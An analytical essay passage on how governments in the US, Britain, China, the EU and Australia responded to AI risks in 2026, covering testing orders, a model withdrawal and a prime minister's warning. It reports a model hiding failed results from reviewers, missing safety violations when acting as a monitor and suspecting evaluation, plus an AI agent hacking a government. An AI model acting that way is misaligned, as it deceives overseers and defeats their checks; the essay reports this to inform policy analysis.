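Rivalry between states makes COVID-19 an even weaker comparison for AI. Countries competed for masks and vaccines, but closing schools did not give a rival the lead in a strategic technology, as halting a leading AI company might. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, before the decision to use the bomb, yet the project continued at full speed. A government could have a good record in pandemics without ever having had to decide whether to stop a race that its own officials had spent years trying to win.

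Observers should therefore look more at how a government responded to past warnings than at death rates when judging how it will handle AI. Britain's 2016 exercises produced written lessons, and anyone with access to the files can check which ones officials had acted on by the end of 2019. The same check would work for the findings of an AI exercise or a model evaluation, without waiting for a disaster.

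## How governments have handled AI decisions in 2026

Governments received warnings about AI in 2026, and some responded within days. A government can restrict a model because it understands the danger or because it dislikes the company, and its announcement may look the same either way.

For each decision, it helps to ask what the decision-makers knew and who told them, how fast they acted, which options they considered, whether they corrected course, and whether outsiders can check the answers. None of the decisions below was clearly pivotal, since a later minister could reverse any of them. They still show which steps, from getting information to correcting course, worked when the stakes were real.

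### The June order in Washington

In early June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the Asia Society, the order in effect created the first American framework for classified testing of frontier models. Security agencies, in coordination with CAISI, measure how well a model can find vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and damage critical infrastructure. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government encourages its developer to hand it over for up to 30 days before release.

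The order is fairly good evidence that somebody in the White House understood why timing matters. Officials who see a model only after its release can't help power companies fix their systems beforehand. Thirty days is less than half the time METR's team spent at Anthropic in the autumn, but testing one model's hacking skills is a narrower job than estimating the pace of a company's research.

The order's focus on cyberattacks is harder to interpret. It could reflect a judgment that hacking was the most urgent danger. But the White House cyber office played a large part in drafting the order and wanted to become the lead agency for frontier models, so it had a bureaucratic reason to define the problem as cybersecurity.

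The administration had other options. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analysed OpenAI's plan of 2 June, which would require CAISI to test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Two members of Congress, one from each party, had also published a draft AI bill.

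Khan's analysis gives the administration a partial defence, because an order that starts with hacking is easier to carry out. Testers can at least check whether an attack worked, whereas nobody has an accepted way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement or a model's potential for loss of control. OpenAI's plan leaves "severe risk" undefined, though several of its duties depend on the term. Disputes about definitions can last for years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

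But Khan finds that even tests for cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed methods, which weakens this defence. A compulsory test would also restrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to run it. If three companies released models in the same month and the centre could test only one, the other two would wait for the deadline to pass. OpenAI's plan would also have replaced state laws such as California's, and Khan worries most that Congress might abolish those laws before the federal system could work. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do better to run the assessments itself than to wait for a private auditing industry to develop.

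### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June, less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, gives both dates.

The administration barred "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because, the Asia Society reports, foreign adversaries and non-state groups might *jailbreak* it, or get around its safeguards. That danger is real, but AISI's tests had shown that other systems could be jailbroken too. The danger depends on how much harm a model could do once its safeguards have failed, so the decision makes sense only if officials believed that Fable 5 was unusually capable or its weaknesses unusually easy to exploit.

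The restriction was also a poor match for the stated danger. Criminals in the United States can use a jailbreak as well as foreign spies can, and most foreign users are neither criminals nor spies. Companies can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a model, so officials might have foreseen that Anthropic would suspend access for all its customers.

This doesn't prove that the officials misunderstood the danger. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, and Congress had not given the government a power specifically to suspend a dangerous model. Officials may have known exactly what they wanted and used the closest law they had. In that case, the episode is better evidence of a gap in the law than of how well anyone understood jailbreaks.

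The withdrawal may have undermined its own purpose abroad. The Asia Society suggests that the withdrawal pushed companies and national leaders to consider Chinese open-source models. The US government cannot shut these models off, so if a hospital in Jakarta switches to one, Washington loses the ability to suspend the hospital's access in a later emergency. An official who was thinking about open weights would have counted this as a disadvantage of the withdrawal.

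The administration may also have wanted to punish a critic. Anthropic had been in a long dispute with the Department of War and with David Sacks, who was influential in the White House. In April the White House had pushed out CAISI's new head because he had worked at Anthropic. The timing was also convenient for that, since two days before the withdrawal Anthropic had publicly proposed giving the government the power to block models.

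The treatment of OpenAI helps to separate the two explanations. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Suppose an observer initially thinks that security and hostility to Anthropic are equally likely motives. Suppose also that a government worried about security would restrict a strong OpenAI model 60% of the time, and one pursuing a grudge against Anthropic only 20% of the time (all the figures are invented). The chance that security was the motive then rises to

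60 ÷ (60 + 20) = 75%

The difference in treatment lowers it again somewhat, because OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got an order. But OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Some people may also have had one motive and others the other.

The American government did well on speed. It took two leading models off the market, which no other government outside China could have done with American companies' products. It also reversed itself within 19 days, which was easy because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers. If the government restored the models because Anthropic had fixed a weakness and government testers had confirmed the fix, the reversal would be an example of officials learning from evidence. It would show only that the government responds to pressure if the reason was complaints from customers and allies. A dated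 test result from late June would establish which explanation is right.

### A licence by another name

The June order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But Lawfare calls the outcome a licensing system in practice, because developers now know that the Commerce Department can stop their sales if they decline a voluntary request. The Asia Society had reported in July that some people in the industry and in Washington expected something like this and disliked it because they thought any restraint would help China.

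In an emergency, officials can use an informal licence within a day, without waiting for Congress to agree on a definition of severe risk. But developers have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal, and officials can treat two similar models differently without explaining why. One project announced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* aims to fix part of this through independent assessment and published criteria for the order's "trusted partners".

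In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials were withholding details of how the framework operated. There is a good reason to keep the test questions and the passing score secret, since foreign governments could learn from them which hacking skills the United States considers dangerous, and perhaps which ones it already has. That reason is much less convincing for the number of models tested, the name of the official who decides, or the average length of a delay, none of which would help a hacker.

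Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who restricted GPT-5.6 had read a careful evaluation or a one-page summary from a rival company. CAISI could have supplied some of the missing evidence, but it had stopped publishing evaluations in June.

ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September social media post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Like a grave speech, the post is weak evidence about understanding, because a president's words can be a poor guide to what the government will do. By then the administration had restricted three models in a few months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI needs no controls.

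### Three days in London

In late November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, to take some services offline. On Saturday 28 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), from AISI's director and its director of research, is dated the next day. On Monday Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other House of Commons committees, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point".

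Burnham got his information from the heads of AI companies and from AISI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he pressed Amodei and Hassabis on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. They know things that no official does, but he was also asking them how to regulate their own companies. Amodei had just published a plan for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, so his answer was fairly predictable. AISI's letter mattered more because its staff had run their own tests and had no product to sell.

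The letter contained more measurement than most official warnings do. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February, newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. The difference is large over a year:

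2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

A system that can handle a one-hour task today would handle a task of nearly three hours after a year of progress at the old pace, or more than five hours at the new pace.

De Zoete and Burnikell also described how far AI had taken over the work of building AI, citing figures reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated that the use of its research agents in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

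Companies hope to have AI systems check one another's work as people do less of it. AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggest how that could fail. The model hid failed results from reviewers. As a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it was also shown the *chain of thought*, a model's written reasoning. It also suspected in 85% of runs that someone was examining it.

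The letter's conclusion was more cautious than the headlines. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". This is another case of the evidence dilemma, which a government's own experts here apply to the risk that worries them most.

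Ministers often drop such caveats. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Burnham read this one out to the committee and added that it was not "all doom". His office was less careful in its announcement, which describes AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", though forecasters such as Aschenbrenner had been predicting rapid progress for years.

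### How good was the statement?

The questions that Jarvis's answer about the risk register mostly failed in February give a better result for Burnham in November:

| Question | Burnham's statement |
|---|---|
| Does it explain how the harm could happen? | Partly; AI could improve itself in ways people can't understand or be sure of controlling |
| Does it describe the uncertainty? | Yes, in AISI's words, but without a probability |
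| Does it commit money, powers or a deadline? | Money and deadlines, but no new power over developers |
| Does it name evidence that would change the policy? | No |
| Could someone check it? | Yes; the letter behind it is public |

Britain stands apart because any scientist can compare what its experts wrote with what the prime minister told Parliament, which nobody can do for the American decisions of June. Downing Street published the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) on the day of the hearing, and Burnham (2026) put his case to MPs in writing that evening, in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

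In July, the minister presenting Britain's risk register warned only about criminals who weaponise AI. By the end of November, the prime minister was describing loss of control over AI in terms his own experts had given him. This suggests that AISI's advice still reached Downing Street after Jade Leung gave up both full-time posts.

But much of what Burnham announced has other plausible causes. The attack on the benefits system had made AI a political problem for him regardless of the letter, and he called it "unbelievable" that the issue had become so prominent since he took office in July. Britain was also about to take over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, and needed a theme. The Budget had already provided another £500 million, so the letter can't have prompted that funding, although earlier advice from AISI might have. The money has to pay for cyber defences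 and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier models, and the announcement doesn't give the split.

The timing is another reason for doubt. The shorter doubling time dates from February. If AISI had worked it out by spring, the head of government took more than half a year to respond publicly, and may have done so partly because of a cyberattack.

### Too weak or too alarmed?

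The measures do not fit the warning very well. Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack and a review of every department's cyber defences, and he promised a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. A bill before Parliament will bring data centres under cyber security rules and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. It did not cover government services, including those of the department that had just been attacked, so ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should.

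All of this addresses people who use AI as a weapon, but the letter was mainly about AI that people can no longer control. Even a skilful criminal attack on a benefits office is not evidence that people have lost control of AI. Burnham reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase is alarming, although some of it could come from victims who had learned to look for signs of AI.

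Burnham's response to the risk of losing control of AI was mostly diplomatic. He wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI is kept from bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could settle which department leads in an AI emergency.

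The compact is due at a summit in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling in just under five months, it will by then be more than five times what it is today. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long, but his nearer-term measures are voluntary. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

In September, over 70 British MPs and peers asked Burnham to support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. It had a point, since a British law would bind Google DeepMind's staff in London but no laboratory in California. That argument is weaker against a law giving AISI access to models sold in Britain, but the government had not passed that either.

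Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, made a different criticism in October, that the government wanted to lead the world but could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover. The November package mixed cyber defence with global principles, which seems consistent with that disagreement. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes that two days after the hearing the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". The advice is sensible if an attack might close one bank for a week, but it would not help with an AI system that nobody can switch off.

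The American president, by contrast, had already dismissed the need for international guardrails, and an official in Washington could reasonably ask why a prime minister should alarm the public because of a belief his own experts call highly uncertain. The best answer, which is in the letter, is that clear evidence may arrive only when the acceleration is under way, so a government that waits for certainty has in effect decided not to act in time. This justifies gathering information and preparing powers now, but it would not by itself justify a ban, which Burnham didn't propose.

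### Beijing's rules and two accounts of a summit

China had binding rules for AI before 2026. Providers of public AI services have needed security assessments since 2023 and have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft rules for AI companions that imitate human personalities. The draft would require providers to step in when users become dependent on the companions. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added AI to the national Cybersecurity Law.

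These rules show that Chinese officials follow how people use AI and can turn a concern into a legal requirement within months. China compares well with any democracy on speed and legal authority. The rules are weaker evidence that anyone in the leadership understands severe risks, because they mainly cover services offered to the public, not models that developers use internally. A government that only wanted to control what citizens read and say would also have written most of them. An order to a laboratory about an unreleased model would be better evidence of understanding, but if there has been one, Beijing would probably have kept it secret.

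China's diplomacy is just as ambiguous. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a headquarters in Shanghai. A government that feared an uncontrolled race would want such a body, but so would one that wanted influence over countries without frontier developers. China gave up very little by proposing it. Letting the organisation's staff test an unreleased Chinese model would be a much bigger concession, and so better evidence that China fears such a race.

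The 2026 meetings between the US and Chinese presidents show how hard it is to establish even what governments have agreed. After their May summit in Beijing, China announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal outcome, but Washington had issued no matching statement by July, according to the Asia Society. The United States announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents only in September, after another summit, Axios reported.

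In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

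The accounts don't contradict each other, but they describe different commitments. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a telephone line to a cap on training. Human control over all AI is a much broader principle than human involvement in military decisions, and much easier to endorse, since nobody has to count or inspect anything. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was narrow enough for an observer to recognise a violation, and in July 2026 the Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

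Trump's change of language between September and November might mean that advisers had persuaded him, but it might equally mean that he wanted a successful summit, where AI was one subject alongside trade. Who attends the next round of talks would be a better sign. If CAISI's testers and their Chinese counterparts take part, both leaders are probably serious about the talks. The Asia Society expects progress to take one or two years and to depend on direct contact between technical experts. It suggests starting with nuclear and biological misuse, because neither government wants a third party to gain such weapons. Hacking is a more urgent subject but a harder one, since the United States accuses China of attacks on its infrastructure.

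### Europe delays one set of duties and keeps another

The European Union made its main AI decisions of 2026 by amending the AI Act. The Act's duties for *high-risk* systems, those used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

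Most high-risk systems could harm an applicant or a patient, but few could help anyone build a weapon, so the delay wasn't a retreat from severe risks. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. Industry had lobbied hard against the duties and many European leaders feared falling behind, which would also have been enough to produce the delay. One EU envoy warned in late 2026 that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, The Straits Times reported.

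When legislators reopened the EU's AI Act, they eased the part that burdened thousands of European firms but kept the part aimed at frontier developers. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on the most capable general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. This would be consistent with legislators having understood where the larger danger lies, but also with their having noticed that most frontier developers are American, so a delay would have helped foreign companies and few voters.

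The same amendment banned AI apps that produce fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. The EU can therefore add a prohibition to a complex law in about a year when the harm is already visible and almost nobody defends it. Neither condition holds for an AI system that might one day resist control. A better test of the Commission's understanding will be its first decision on whether to demand access to an unusually capable model when its own specialists disagree about the evidence.

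### An incident in Australia

Smaller governments have mostly had to react to decisions made elsewhere, but AI systems can also affect them directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a September 2026 CNN report about an OpenAI agent and a hack in Australia as an example of AI agents hacking governments.

Being hacked is poor evidence that a government lacks understanding. Britain has one of the strongest expert bodies in the world, and an attacker with AI tools still disrupted its benefits system. How a government found out about an attack is better evidence. If Australia's own security staff noticed the intrusion and recognised that an AI agent was responsible, the country has a capability that many larger ones lack. If OpenAI told the government, Australia depended on a foreign company's honesty and speed. If the government learned of it from a journalist, the process for alerting it had failed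 at the first step.

A government in this position would also need the company's cooperation to reconstruct what the agent had done, because the company holds the records of the agent's instructions and reasoning. Whether the Australian government obtained those records, and how many days it took, would be better evidence of its readiness for the next incident than any statement its ministers made about this one.
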